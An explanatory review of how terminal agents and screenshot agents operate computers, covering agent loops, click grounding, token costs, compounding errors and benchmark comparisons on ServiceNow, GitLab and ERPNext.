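# Terminal Agents and Screenshot Agents on General Computer Tasks

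## How terminal agents and screenshot agents work

An AI agent that uses a computer consists of a large language model and a program that lets the model operate a machine. The model takes text, and now also images, as input and produces text. The program turns that text into shell commands, browser actions or mouse movements, so the model can file an expense claim, tidy a spreadsheet or delete old videos from a phone.

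Developers connect a model to a computer in two main ways. A terminal agent runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and code, and reads the output as text. These commands and code can include calls to APIs, the documented requests through which one program reads or changes data in another. A screenshot agent receives images of the screen and acts with the mouse and keyboard. Many papers call it a GUI agent, after the graphical user interface it operates.

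Researchers comparing terminal agents and screenshot agents on ordinary work, such as office documents, business software and web errands, disagree about which does better. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the agents in each study could read and do, which are hard to see without knowing how the agents work.

### The loop

Both kinds of agent repeat the same cycle: the model receives an observation, chooses an action that changes the computer, and receives a new observation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's terminal agent. A program called the harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a request to use a tool or a final message to the user, which ends the cycle. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds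 the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, write the cycle down as a formula for a screenshot agent, and it fits a terminal agent just as well. In slightly different letters, let $g$ be the task, $x_t$ the state of the software at step $t$, $o_t$ the observation and $a_t$ the action. The agent $A$ picks each action, with some element of chance, from the task and everything it has seen and done so far:

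$$a_t \sim A(g;\ o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t)$$

The software $F$ then turns the old state and the action into a new state and a new observation:

$$F(x_t, a_t) = (x_{t+1}, o_{t+1})$$

The agent receives only $o_t$, a partial report of $x_t$, and the interface determines which part of $x_t$ the report covers. For example, a screenshot doesn't show what is behind another window, and a directory listing doesn't show what the photographs in the directory look like.

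The history grows with every step, but a model can take in only a limited amount at once, called its context window. Bolin explains that Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Aggarwal and Welleck's screenshot harness keeps the text and discards the ten oldest screenshots whenever it holds twenty.

In Bolin's example of a single terminal cycle, the model writes a request for the tool "shell", with the command `cat README.md` and the folder in which to run it. Codex runs the command and returns the contents of the file as text. If the file had not existed, Codex would have returned an error message in the same way.

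Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, gives an example of a screenshot agent. A user asks the model Claude to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. After receiving a screenshot, Claude writes `left_click` with the coordinates (512, 742), then requests a new `screenshot`. The developer's program clicks at that point, captures the display and sends back an image file. The coordinates are measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot, so a program that shrinks its screenshots before sending them has to scale the coordinates up before it clicks. Claude has 17 such actions, including dragging, scrolling, pressing a key combination, waiting, and zooming in on text too small to read.

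The model can send several actions in one batch, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, without checking the screen after every click. The program runs the actions in order and stops at the first failure, because text typed after a failed click would go to the wrong place. The loop in OpenAI's *Computer use* guide also lets the model return several actions at once. Step counts therefore depend on whether a harness allows batches, and one study may count as a single step what another counts as several.

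Without a screenshot, the model learns little about what a click did. Anthropic's documentation allows the program to respond to a click with only "OK", which confirms that the click happened but not that it opened the right menu. The documentation also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests prompting it to take and assess a screenshot after each step.

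### One file, deleted twice

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents on Android phones. One example gives both kinds of agent the small task of deleting the video backup_funny_zebra.mp4 from the Movies folder. The screenshot agent took seven steps. It opened the Files app, went through a menu to the Movies folder, searched for the video, deleted it and confirmed the deletion. After each tap, it needed a new screenshot to see where it was.

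The terminal agent took three steps. It listed the files in the folder (`ls`), removed the video (`rm`) and listed the files again to make sure it had gone. It could do this because Android is built on Linux, and a developer tool called the Android Debug Bridge accepts shell commands for the phone from outside. Both agents found the video, deleted it and checked the result, but the screenshot agent had to recognise menus and buttons, while the terminal agent had to know where Android keeps its files and what the commands are called.

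Gu and colleagues picked this task as an illustration, so the difference between seven and three is not a general measure. Programmers invented shells for jobs like deleting a file by name, but shells have no comparable command for reading the total off a photographed receipt.

### Forms in between

Few working systems are purely one or the other. The main arrangements differ in what the model reads and what it writes:

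| Arrangement | The model reads | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot agent | Images of the screen | Clicks at pixel coordinates, keystrokes |
| Code that drives the screen | Images, and text that the script prints | Scripts that move the mouse and type |
| Browser agent with an accessibility tree | A text list of page elements, often with screenshots | Clicks on listed elements, keystrokes |
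| Tool-use agent | Text results | The name of a predefined operation, with its details |
| Terminal agent | Output of commands, replies from APIs | Commands and code |

An accessibility tree is a text description of the elements on a screen or page. Software makers provide it for screen readers and similar aids. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* returns this tree with a label on each element, such as `link "Getting started", ref_2`. To open that page, the model sends a click command for ref_2 without having to find the link in an image. The label still works if the page layout shifts.

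This approach depends on somebody writing the descriptions, and many site owners do it badly. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the top one million websites in which 95.9% of home pages had accessibility errors, with an average of 56.8 errors per page. Some content, such as a drawing canvas or a remote desktop window, has no useful description. Anthropic says Claude uses screenshots and coordinates instead in those cases.

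A headless browser is an ordinary browser that runs without opening a window. A script can load a page in it, fill in a form and read the result, all from a terminal, so a terminal agent can use websites that offer no API. The script can also take a screenshot, so a model using a headless browser may read text, images or both.

Fixed tool lists often come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which a separate program, the MCP server, offers a model a set of named operations, such as creating a record or listing open tickets. The agent picks an operation and fills in the details. If no operation fits the job, the agent can't do it, whereas a terminal agent can write its own call to the underlying API. MCP doesn't specify how the operations are carried out. For example, the browser-automation project Playwright offers an MCP server whose operations are clicks and keystrokes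 in a browser, based on the accessibility tree. Bolin shows MCP tools alongside the shell in Codex's own tool list, so a commercial terminal agent may well be a tool-use agent too.

Agents that control the screen through code are harder to classify, because they write code like terminal agents but still depend on pixels. OpenAI recommends that developers let its model GPT-6 Astra write scripts with a library such as PyAutoGUI, which can move the mouse and take screenshots. A script can contain loops and conditions, so a single reply from the model may produce dozens of clicks.

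Many of the "web agents" in published comparisons read text as well as pixels. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compares terminal agents with web agents that "operate through graphical interfaces". Those web agents ran on Playwright's MCP server, which gave them 21 tools, including accessibility-tree snapshots, screenshots and a way to run JavaScript in the page. Because they had a good deal of text to work from, results against them are weak evidence about agents that have only the screen.

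### How the models learned to click

For some time, language models could not accurately point to things in an image. In 2023, GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, could describe a picture but could hardly produce accurate coordinates for anything in it. To work around this, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, used image-segmentation models to divide the picture into regions and printed a number or letter on each one. GPT-4V then only had to name the mark, and a lookup converted it into a location.

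Yang and colleagues tested the method mostly on photographs, but builders of computer agents adopted it to number buttons. Their programs usually located the buttons by reading the page's HTML or accessibility tree. Gou and colleagues observed in 2024 that most agents for graphical interfaces still relied on such text, and argued for doing without it.

Gou and colleagues split the work between two models. A general model used the screenshot to write a plan in words, such as clicking the heart under a certain shirt. A specialised model, UGround, took that description and the screenshot and returned coordinates. Most of the training data came from web pages, since a page's code gives the exact position of every element in its image. They collected 10 million elements from 1.3 million screenshots.

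On ScreenSpot, a test of 1,272 single instructions on phone, desktop and web screens, GPT-4 found the right element 16.2% of the time, GPT-4o 18.3% and UGround 73.3%. A later and larger UGround reached 89.4%. If each click independently had an 89.4% chance of success and the agent never recovered from a miss, it would complete a ten-click task about a third of the time. At 73.3%, it would succeed about one time in 22. These estimates are too low because real agents notice and repair some misses, but the way errors compound explains why researchers worked so hard on pointing.

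The separate model soon became unnecessary. Anthropic released computer use on 22 October 2024 with a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Willison, a software developer who writes a blog on language models, thought the model's most important new feature was its ability to return coordinates on a screenshot, which earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not do. Research models changed in the same way. *ScienceBoard* (2025), a benchmark of scientific software, lists UGround alongside UI-TARS, a single model that takes only screenshots and produces the mouse and keyboard actions. In November 2026 Aggarwal and Welleck described the problem as solved by training, because the model that writes code and does mathematics also outputs click coordinates as ordinary text.

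Findings from 2023 and 2024 that agents could not click buttons accurately therefore describe models that have long since been replaced. Pointing still needs some care. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*, from May 2026, calls click accuracy the foundation of any such system and first advises scaling screenshots down before sending them.

The first general-purpose screenshot agent from a major laboratory can reasonably be dated to Anthropic's October 2024 release. Terminal agents have no clear starting date, because researchers were already giving models a shell in 2024, in projects such as SWE-agent. They became products in 2025, when OpenAI launched Codex CLI (in April, according to Bolin) and Anthropic released Claude Code. These products were meant for programmers, but they are general-purpose in the sense that a shell can reach most of what is on a computer,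 and people began using them for other tasks too.

### Scores, and what a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers compare the two kinds of agent by giving both a set of tasks and counting successes. A program called a verifier inspects the computer afterwards to check whether each task was completed. The verifiers in *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of desktop tasks, check only the application's final state, not how the agent reached it, so they can in principle grade both kinds of agent. But Gu and colleagues had to leave out one phone benchmark because its verifier needed a description of what was on the screen, which a terminal agent never produces.

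A verifier usually makes several checks per task. The success rate, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the full pass rate in *GUI vs. CLI*, is the share of tasks in which every check passes. A partial score is the average share of checks passed. The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose there are ten tasks with four checks each. An agent that passes every check on five tasks and none on the other five has a success rate of 50% and a partial score of 50%. An agent that passes three of the four checks on every task has a success rate of zero and a partial score of 75%, but the first agent is better for someone who needs tasks completed.

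Success rates also vary by chance. Bechard and colleagues estimate the standard error of a success rate $p$ over $n$ tasks with the usual formula for a proportion, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a 75% success rate on the 192 tasks of their smallest test set, the standard error is about three percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between agents on that set could easily be due to chance.

A comparison of interfaces has to keep the model, the task, the computer's starting state, the verifier and the permissions the same. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations varied the applications, the states and verifiers, and the permitted actions all at once. A score on OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop tasks, cannot be compared with a score on Terminal-Bench, which tests them on command-line work. Zhou and colleagues instead gave both kinds of agent the same starting states and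 verifiers. They also rewrote instructions that specified what to click so that they described only the desired result.

The model is the condition that researchers most often fail to hold constant. Bechard and colleagues tested each of their models with every interface. Gu and colleagues kept the tasks and verifier fixed and describe the interface as the only variable, but their terminal agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.7, while the screenshot agents they ran themselves used much smaller open models. Some of the difference they found may be due to the models.

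The harness also affects an agent's success rate. Gu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same phone tasks with a plain shell in three different harnesses, and its success rate ranged from 58.9% to 69.5%. That difference is as large as many of the gaps that studies attribute to the interface.

Permissions are the hardest condition to match, because a shell and a screen give access to different things. Through the Android Debug Bridge, for example, an agent can read battery history and notification logs that no screen displays. Researchers can give both agents the same account and data, but they still have to decide how much of the shell's power to allow. Bechard and colleagues let their terminal agents write any code against a platform's API. Zhou and colleagues allowed changes only through a prepared set of commands for each application, called skills, and prohibited direct file edits,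 reasoning that free coding would measure programming ability instead of the interface. Both groups describe their agents as working from a command line, but rewriting a spreadsheet file in Python is a quite different task from changing it only with the commands supplied.

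## What the design of each interface implies for cost, reliability and reach

Some differences between terminal agents and screenshot agents are predictable from the design of the agent loop, without experiments. Every step costs money and can go wrong, and the interface affects how many steps a task takes. The interface also determines which software an agent can operate.

### The price of a long history

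Developers pay for a language model by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Images use tokens too, and Anthropic estimates roughly 1,000 to 1,800 for a screenshot. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole history at every step, and the developer pays for the first screenshot again each time until the task ends.

Suppose each observation has $k$ tokens. The first step sends $k$ tokens, the next $2k$, then $3k$, and so on. Over $n$ steps the input comes to

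$$k(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

With $k = 1{,}500$, 10 steps use 82,500 input tokens and 50 steps use 1,912,500, so five times as many steps cost about 23 times as much. The formula leaves out the standing instructions and the model's own output, which add to the cost under either interface.

Doubling the size of each observation doubles the input tokens an agent processes, but doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples them, because the model rereads the history at every step. Much of a terminal agent's expected saving therefore comes from taking fewer steps. In the phone example, a screenshot agent deleted a video in seven steps and a terminal agent in three. If every observation were $k$ tokens, they would process $28k$ and $6k$ tokens of observations. Text observations are also often smaller, since a short directory listing may take only fifty tokens. But command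 output, unlike a screenshot, has no maximum size. A terminal agent that prints a 5,000-row table into its history has to process every row again at each later step.

Harness designers can bring token use well below what the formula gives, most simply by keeping only the latest few screenshots. If the harness keeps three, no step sends more than $3k$ tokens, and 50 steps use 220,500. The agent loses information, however, and *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a direct trade-off in which a longer screenshot history can improve accuracy but always uses more tokens. Anthropic considers simple deletion good enough for tasks under about 50 actions. For longer tasks, it recommends writing a summary before deleting anything, so that the agent still has its instructions and a record of what it has already tried.

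Caching lowers the price of old tokens without deleting them. The provider stores the part of the prompt it has already processed, and when the next call begins with the same part, Anthropic charges 10% of the normal rate for it. If the harness keeps every screenshot, 50 steps then cost as much as 258,750 tokens at full price (ignoring any charge for storage). The discount requires the stored part to stay identical, so a developer who deletes one old screenshot per step loses most of it. Anthropic's remedy is to delete screenshots in groups, for example 25 at once, while keeping the latest three. For its newest models, Anthropic advises developers not to delete screenshots in their own programs, because this invalidates reasoning that the model has saved since. It offers to clear them on its servers instead.

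Batching several inputs into one reply reduces the number of steps. The table applies the formula to a 50-click task, counting each cached token as a tenth of an uncached one.

| What the harness does | Input for 50 clicks, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|
| Resends every screenshot | 1,912,500 |
| Resends every screenshot, with caching | 258,750 |
| Keeps the latest three, deleting one per step | 220,500 |
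| Deletes 25 at a time, with caching | about 180,000 |
| Runs five clicks per step and resends every screenshot | 82,500 |

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested batching several actions into one reply on OSWorld's desktop tasks. When GPT-6 Astra was limited to one action per reply, its score stayed at 91.6%, but its mean time per task rose from 127 to 183 seconds. At a low reasoning setting, the same model finished a task in 5.9 batches on average. If each step resends all earlier screenshots, six steps at 1,500 tokens per screenshot use only 31,500 tokens in total, so the quadratic growth hardly matters on tasks this short.

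Cost matters more on long tasks. GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.71 per task on OSWorld and $7.39 on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, at slightly different reasoning settings. But Gemini 3.8 Flash matched GPT-6 Astra's OSWorld score in almost the same time for $0.11 per task, about a sixth of the cost, using the same interface.

Extra reasoning can also save tokens overall if it reduces the number of steps. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview at two reasoning settings. At the low setting, it generated 1,598 tokens per task and took 56 steps, many of which repeated an action that had already failed. At the medium setting, it generated 4,125 tokens and took 32.5 steps, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. If a harness resent all earlier screenshots at every step, at 1,500 tokens each, the roughly 2,500 extra output tokens would save about 1.6 million input tokens per task.

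For recurring tasks, developers can have a model turn a recorded screen session into a program and run that program from then on. The number of runs needed to break even is the cost of writing the program divided by the saving per run. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 4 to 17 runs. Some attempts produce no usable program, so the developer pays for the attempt and still needs the agent. The cost argument against screenshots is therefore strongest for long tasks that an agent does only once or twice.

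### How errors add up

If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and a single failure ruins the task, an agent completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it completes 10 steps about 90% of the time and 50 steps about 61%. The chance falls below one half at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

Under this model, the interface that needs fewer steps is more reliable if its steps are as reliable as the other's. A terminal step may well be less reliable than a click, because it can be a script that does the work of ten clicks. If each click succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed about 90% of the time, so the script needs only a 90% success rate to match them.

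Kwa and colleagues measured how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer, with length defined as the time a human would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant risk of failure per minute of that time fitted their results well. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 80% becomes 64%. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

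In 2026 Ord dropped the assumption that an agent's risk of failure is constant, concluding that it falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the available data can't show this either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has 99.9% reliability per step on half of its tasks and 95% on the rest. The constant-risk formula, applied to the average reliability, predicts that the agent will complete 27% of 50-step tasks, but it actually completes 51%, nearly all of them easy ones. The tasks still running after many steps are also mostly easy, so the risk appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. Researchers would have to run the same tasks repeatedly to separate the two explanations.

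The formula also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds repair by classing a run at each step as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step in its illustrative example, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. An agent that never repairs anything avoids failure for 50 steps about 43% of the time, while one with a 50% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step does so about 88% of the time. Noticing mistakes can therefore matter more than avoiding them. But the same paper cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

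Whether an agent notices a mistake depends partly on what the interface returns. A failed command usually produces an error message. In a run that Bechard and colleagues describe, a terminal agent ordering an iPad Pro sent requests to addresses that didn't exist, read the errors, tried other addresses and completed the order. A screenshot agent that misplaces a click has to recognise the mistake from the next image.

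Text responses can also hide failures. ServiceNow, a platform for running a company's internal services, lets an administrator act temporarily as another user. The web agent did this in two clicks. When a terminal agent requested it through what looked like the right address, the server reported success but nothing changed, because the feature depends on browser cookies.

A shell command normally returns its output when it has finished, but a screenshot may show a program that is still responding to the last click. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection that cut the time spent executing actions and capturing screenshots from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task, but GPT-6 Astra's overall time rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds. In one case it opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot taken before the window appeared, and had to ask for another. A model could learn to wait a fraction of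 a second, so the problem comes more from current training than from the use of screenshots.

Batching actions saves steps at some risk to reliability. Anthropic warns that if the first action in a batch misses, the rest may run on a different screen from the one they were planned for. Stopping at the first failure doesn't fully solve this, because the program still records a click on the wrong button as a success. Anthropic recommends batches for tasks such as filling in several fields of a form, and single actions for exploring an unfamiliar program. Aggarwal and Welleck allow batches of up to 16 inputs and always take a screenshot afterwards. Terminal scripts carry a similar risk, although the model can write checks between the commands.

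### The case for text

Bechard and colleagues argue that code and API calls keep a task close to the material language models train on most heavily. Public repositories and manuals contain vast amounts of code and many shell commands, but there is no comparable public record of mouse movements. If this is right, terminal agents should do better with a well-documented API than with an obscure one. Consistent with this prediction, the agents in their study kept two files of notes for themselves on GitLab, a widely used platform for software projects, and 25 on ERPNext, a less common business system.

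But text's advantage in training data depends on what data exists, and developers can make more, as Gou and colleagues did from web pages. Aggarwal and Welleck describe a later stage in which automated systems create tasks in real software, check the results and reward the model for success. The difference in training data therefore helps explain text's early lead, but it is a weaker reason to expect that lead to last.

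Combining operations doesn't depend on training data in the same way. A program can pass the result of one operation to another, repeat operations and make them conditional. Suppose an agent has to write to every customer with an invoice more than 30 days overdue. A script that filters the invoices and loops over the customers is the same length for 400 customers as for four. A screenshot agent that needs three clicks per customer makes 1,200 clicks for 400 customers. If each click is 99.9% reliable and the agent can't recover from errors, it would complete the task about 30% of the time.

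This comparison somewhat overstates the terminal's advantage. Many applications have a button for acting on all selected records, and a screenshot agent that writes scripts to control the mouse can use loops too. Loops also repeat mistakes, so a script with the wrong filter could send 400 wrong letters within seconds.

The remaining argument for terminal agents is that an API can return every matching record with its exact values, while a screen shows only the rows that fit, and the model may misread a digit in the image. The exception is information that software computes for display. Bechard and colleagues give the example of a figure on a dashboard chart, which a terminal agent has to recalculate from the underlying tables. Its answer may differ because of rounding or the chart's own rules.

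### The case for the screen

Advocates of screenshot agents first cite their reach. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that agents using the same interface as people can automate a much wider variety of tasks, because they don't need an API for each piece of software. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024), a survey, makes the same argument and adds that users can watch and understand the agent's clicks.

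A company that sells software to people has to give it an interface they can use, but an API is optional and may cover only some features. Old business systems often have no API, and makers of phone apps commonly restrict outside access. ServiceNow has an extensive API, but it doesn't cover Flow Designer, a drag-and-drop editor for building automatic workflows. Bechard and colleagues call this the one real gap in what their terminal agents could do, and describe such tasks as uncommon.

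Screenshot agents don't need a vendor's help, but a vendor can still limit their reach, for instance by blocking automated visitors to a website. Aggarwal and colleagues left out 74 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, nearly all because they depended on live public services, which can change, go offline or restrict access. Terminal agents can also use a headless browser or a script that controls the mouse, so the argument that screenshot agents have greater reach applies only to comparisons with terminal agents that work purely through text.

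A graphical interface also guides its user. A form can fill in defaults, list the permitted values and prevent the user from continuing if a field is missing, while whoever writes an API request has to know all this in advance. Most of the notes written by Bechard and colleagues' agents contained this kind of information, such as which API field corresponds to which on-screen label. In ERPNext, setting `so_required` to 1 allows invoices without a sales order, the opposite of what the name suggests. An agent that relied on the name would get the wrong result and no error message.

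Defaults and visible choices on a screen probably help an agent most in unfamiliar software, where it would otherwise have to find the rules by trial and error. But reading them takes steps, and screens also contain advertisements, pop-ups and menus irrelevant to the task. On a familiar system, the defaults and choices may add little beyond more screenshots.

### Two appeals to the Bitter Lesson

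Both sides claim support from Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use large amounts of computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge. In computer chess, massive search beat programming in human understanding of the game in 1997, and something similar happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argued that building in knowledge helps at first but progress then stalls, while search and learning keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

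Bechard and colleagues use the lesson to argue for the terminal, mainly against hand-built tool lists. It applies fairly well to those lists, because their agents did worst with a list of 83 narrow operations, and a single general tool for sending API requests closed nearly the whole gap. But this result favors general access over narrow access, and a browser is also a general interface. Its makers didn't design it to put human knowledge into an agent. The lesson therefore gives no reason to prefer a terminal to a screen.

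Aggarwal and Welleck cite Sutton to support general agents that work through a screen. They argue that early screenshot agents used numbered overlays and separate pointing models, which training then made unnecessary. This is closer to Sutton's original examples, because learning replaced aids that researchers had built by hand. Aggarwal and Welleck expect the same in robotics, with one general model replacing specialised ones.

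They treat graphical interfaces and APIs as two ways to operate software, without favouring screens over text, and expect a sufficiently capable agent to succeed equally often with both, though perhaps not equally fast. They still relied on hand-built structure. Before one screenshot agent could navigate 3D scenes and mark objects in videos, they had to write applications for it, which is much like writing an API. Some of these applications had buttons that ran specialised vision models.

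Sutton's essay thus supports general operations over long tool lists, and trained pointing over overlays, but a developer could accept both points and use either interface. Choosing between the interfaces on Sutton's grounds would require knowing which one lets an agent learn more from the same amount of computation. Terminal agents may get more attempts, because a typical computer-use system takes two or three seconds from an action to the next screenshot, and the images use up tokens. Screenshot agents may transfer skills between programs more easily, because clicking and scrolling work the same way in every program, while each API has its own vocabulary. Neither group compared the two kinds of training, so Sutton's argument doesn't settle which interface to choose.

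### An early framework and its forecast

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, set out many of these arguments in March 2025. The researchers, all at Microsoft, compared the two kinds of agent on nine dimensions:

| Dimension | API agent | GUI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Text-based calls | Screenshots or accessibility trees |
| Reliability | Higher with stable APIs | Lower, because layouts change and errors compound |
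| Efficiency | Often a single call | Many clicks and keystrokes |
| Availability | Published functions only | Anything visible on the screen |
| Flexibility | New uses need new functions | Adapts to new features |
| Security | Separate controls for each function | Broad access, harder to restrict |
| Maintainability | Stable while the API is | Redesigns can break it |
| Transparency | Works in the background | Users can watch each step |
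| Human-like interaction | None | Same actions as a person |

Zhang and colleagues derived these entries mostly from the designs and didn't run a controlled test. Their API agent is a tool-use agent, because it chooses from a fixed set of functions and doesn't write programs. Two entries change for a terminal agent. It is more flexible, because it can combine functions in ways their designers didn't plan, and harder to secure, because an unrestricted shell can change or delete any file its user account can.

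They recommend API agents where a stable, documented API exists, or where speed or tight control matters most. They prefer GUI agents for old software, checking how something looks, and graphical work such as drawing. If an API covers only part of a job, they suggest using both. For example, a bank processing a loan could check the applicant's credit score through an API, then update a customer database through its web pages if that database has no API.

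Zhang and colleagues expected the two kinds of agent to converge and described three ways this was already happening. Some vendors put an API in front of a graphical program, so that a call like `GenerateReport(startDate, endDate)` replaced a series of menus. Orchestration systems chose between an API and the screen for each step. Visual design tools let people without programming skills assemble workflows from API calls and screen actions. They also predicted that improvements in AI would help both kinds of agent, because coding assistants would make APIs easier to write and better vision models would make screens easier to use.

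Commercial products have since moved in this direction. The first example in Anthropic's current computer use documentation gives Claude a shell and a text editor as well as the mouse and keyboard, and the documentation describes this combination as typical.

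## Controlled comparisons on business web platforms

If the arguments from design are right, terminal agents should be cheaper than agents that work through a graphical interface, and should fail where software displays something its API doesn't offer. Bechard and colleagues tested this on business software in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (posted March 2026, revised October 2026). They ran four models on the same 729 tasks in ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext, using each model both as a terminal agent and as a browser agent. Each comparison kept the model, tasks and verifiers the same, so differences in the results come from chance, the interface and the instructions that went with it.

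### The tasks and the two agents

The tasks are small office jobs. The 330 ServiceNow tasks include ordering a laptop from a company catalogue, reporting an incident and sorting a list. The 192 GitLab tasks include opening an issue, inviting a colleague to a project and counting someone's commits (saved changes to code). The 207 ERPNext tasks are mostly about records such as invoices, customers and employees. Bechard and colleagues adapted the ServiceNow and GitLab tasks from WorkArena and WebArena, two benchmarks for web agents, and had professional linguists write the ERPNext tasks.

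The borrowed tasks no longer gave agents a starting page, so agents had to find the right page or API address themselves. Instructions that had assumed an open page became more specific. For example, "sort the list by priority" became "sort the incident list by priority". New verifiers compared the platform's state before and after each run. If a task asked for information or a particular page, the verifier checked the answer or link in the agent's final message. A terminal agent could therefore pass a sorting task by working out the web address of the sorted list, without sorting anything on a screen.

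The terminal agent had a shell, login details and a few sample API requests. On ServiceNow, 97.3% of the commands Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran were `curl` requests to the API. The browser agent had a logged-in browser and Playwright's text and screenshot tools, but Bechard and colleagues did not enable the tools for moving the mouse to coordinates, so none of their agents was strictly a screenshot agent.

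### Similar accuracy at a lower cost

| Model | Success, terminal | Success, browser | Cost per task, terminal | Cost per task, browser | Time, terminal | Time, browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% | 72.2% | $0.56 | $3.29 | 53 s | 123 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 79.9% | $1.22 | $3.97 | 77 s | 114 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.5% | 73.4% | $0.19 | $0.43 | 96 s | 117 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.5% | 68.9% | $0.09 | $0.69 | 54 s | 106 s |

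With three of the four models, the terminal and screenshot agents' success rates were within about a point of each other, and each rate had a standard error of about 1.5 points. Only Gemini did clearly better from the terminal. But the terminal agent was always faster, and it was two to eight times cheaper with every model.

The cost per completed task is the total cost divided by the number of successes. With Sonnet, 729 terminal runs cost about $408 and completed 530 tasks, or $0.77 each. The browser runs cost about $2,398 and completed 526 tasks, or $4.56 each, almost six times as much.

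The paper's title suggests that a company could do without browser agents and lose nothing, which is more than these success rates support. With most of the models, the terminal agent only matched the browser agent, and both failed on between a fifth and a third of the tasks. The terminal agent's main advantage is its lower cost. The title is more convincing as a claim about tool-use agents, which completed only 33% to 39% of the tasks. Terminal agents also had a large lead in accuracy with two smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B (46.1% against 25.0%) and Qwen 3.6 27B (54.5% against 34.8%).

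The saving comes only partly from taking fewer steps. Sonnet made 20.2 tool calls per task in the browser and 10.8 from the terminal, but GPT-5.4 made slightly more calls from the terminal (12.1 against 10.5) and still cost less than half as much as in the browser. The browser agent also read far more text at each step, since a full page description is much longer than a typical API reply. Creating a record on ServiceNow took an average of 513,000 tokens in the browser and 42,000 from the terminal.

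The prompts probably contributed to the difference in cost too. Bechard and colleagues told the browser agent to check the page after every action and to fill in complex forms one field at a time. They told the terminal agent to keep its commands short and cut off long output. Playwright has a tool that fills in several fields at once, so a browser agent told to work in fewer steps might have cost a good deal less.

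The choice of model affected the cost as much as the choice of interface. GPT-5.4 in a browser cost $0.43 per task, less than Sonnet in a terminal, and succeeded about as often. A company that uses an expensive model could therefore save money by changing either the model or the interface.

Bechard and colleagues ran two of the comparisons three times to see how much the results varied by chance. With Gemini on ServiceNow, the terminal agent led by 16 points, and with GPT-5.4 on GitLab, the browser agent led by 10. The standard deviation of the success rate was at most 1.4 points on ServiceNow and 2.2 on GitLab, so both leads are much too large to be due to chance.

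### Which tasks suited which agent

The overall scores were similar, but the results differed by platform. With all four models, terminal agents did better on ServiceNow, by 1 to 16 points, and browser agents did better on GitLab, by 2 to 10 points. On ERPNext, terminal agents did better with two models and browser agents with the other two.

The GitLab result is surprising because the models seemed to know GitLab's API best, judging by how few notes they wrote about it. If familiarity with an API mattered most, the terminal agent should have had its largest lead on GitLab. The kinds of task explain the result better. The table gives averages over the four models for nine of the study's 18 task categories, including all seven with a statistically significant difference.

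| Task category | Tasks | Terminal | Browser | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow: creating records | 50 | 89.0% | 67.0% | Terminal better |
| ServiceNow: ordering from the catalogue | 90 | 96.1% | 90.6% | Terminal better |
| ServiceNow: sorting lists | 60 | 75.4% | 62.5% | Terminal better |
| ServiceNow: filtering lists | 60 | 76.7% | 70.0% | No |
| ServiceNow: reading dashboard charts | 40 | 39.1% | 36.2% | No |
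| ServiceNow: impersonating a user | 10 | 0.0% | 95.0% | Browser better |
| GitLab: reading and listing | 55 | 67.6% | 74.9% | Browser better |
| GitLab: social actions | 49 | 71.1% | 81.0% | Browser better |
| ERPNext: tasks with dependent steps | 25 | 71.0% | 57.0% | Terminal better |

The significance tests treat the four models' attempts at the same task as independent, although a task that is hard for one model is often hard for the others. About one of the 18 tests would also look significant by chance. The GitLab reading result is the least certain of the seven, and the results for creating records, impersonation and social actions are much stronger.

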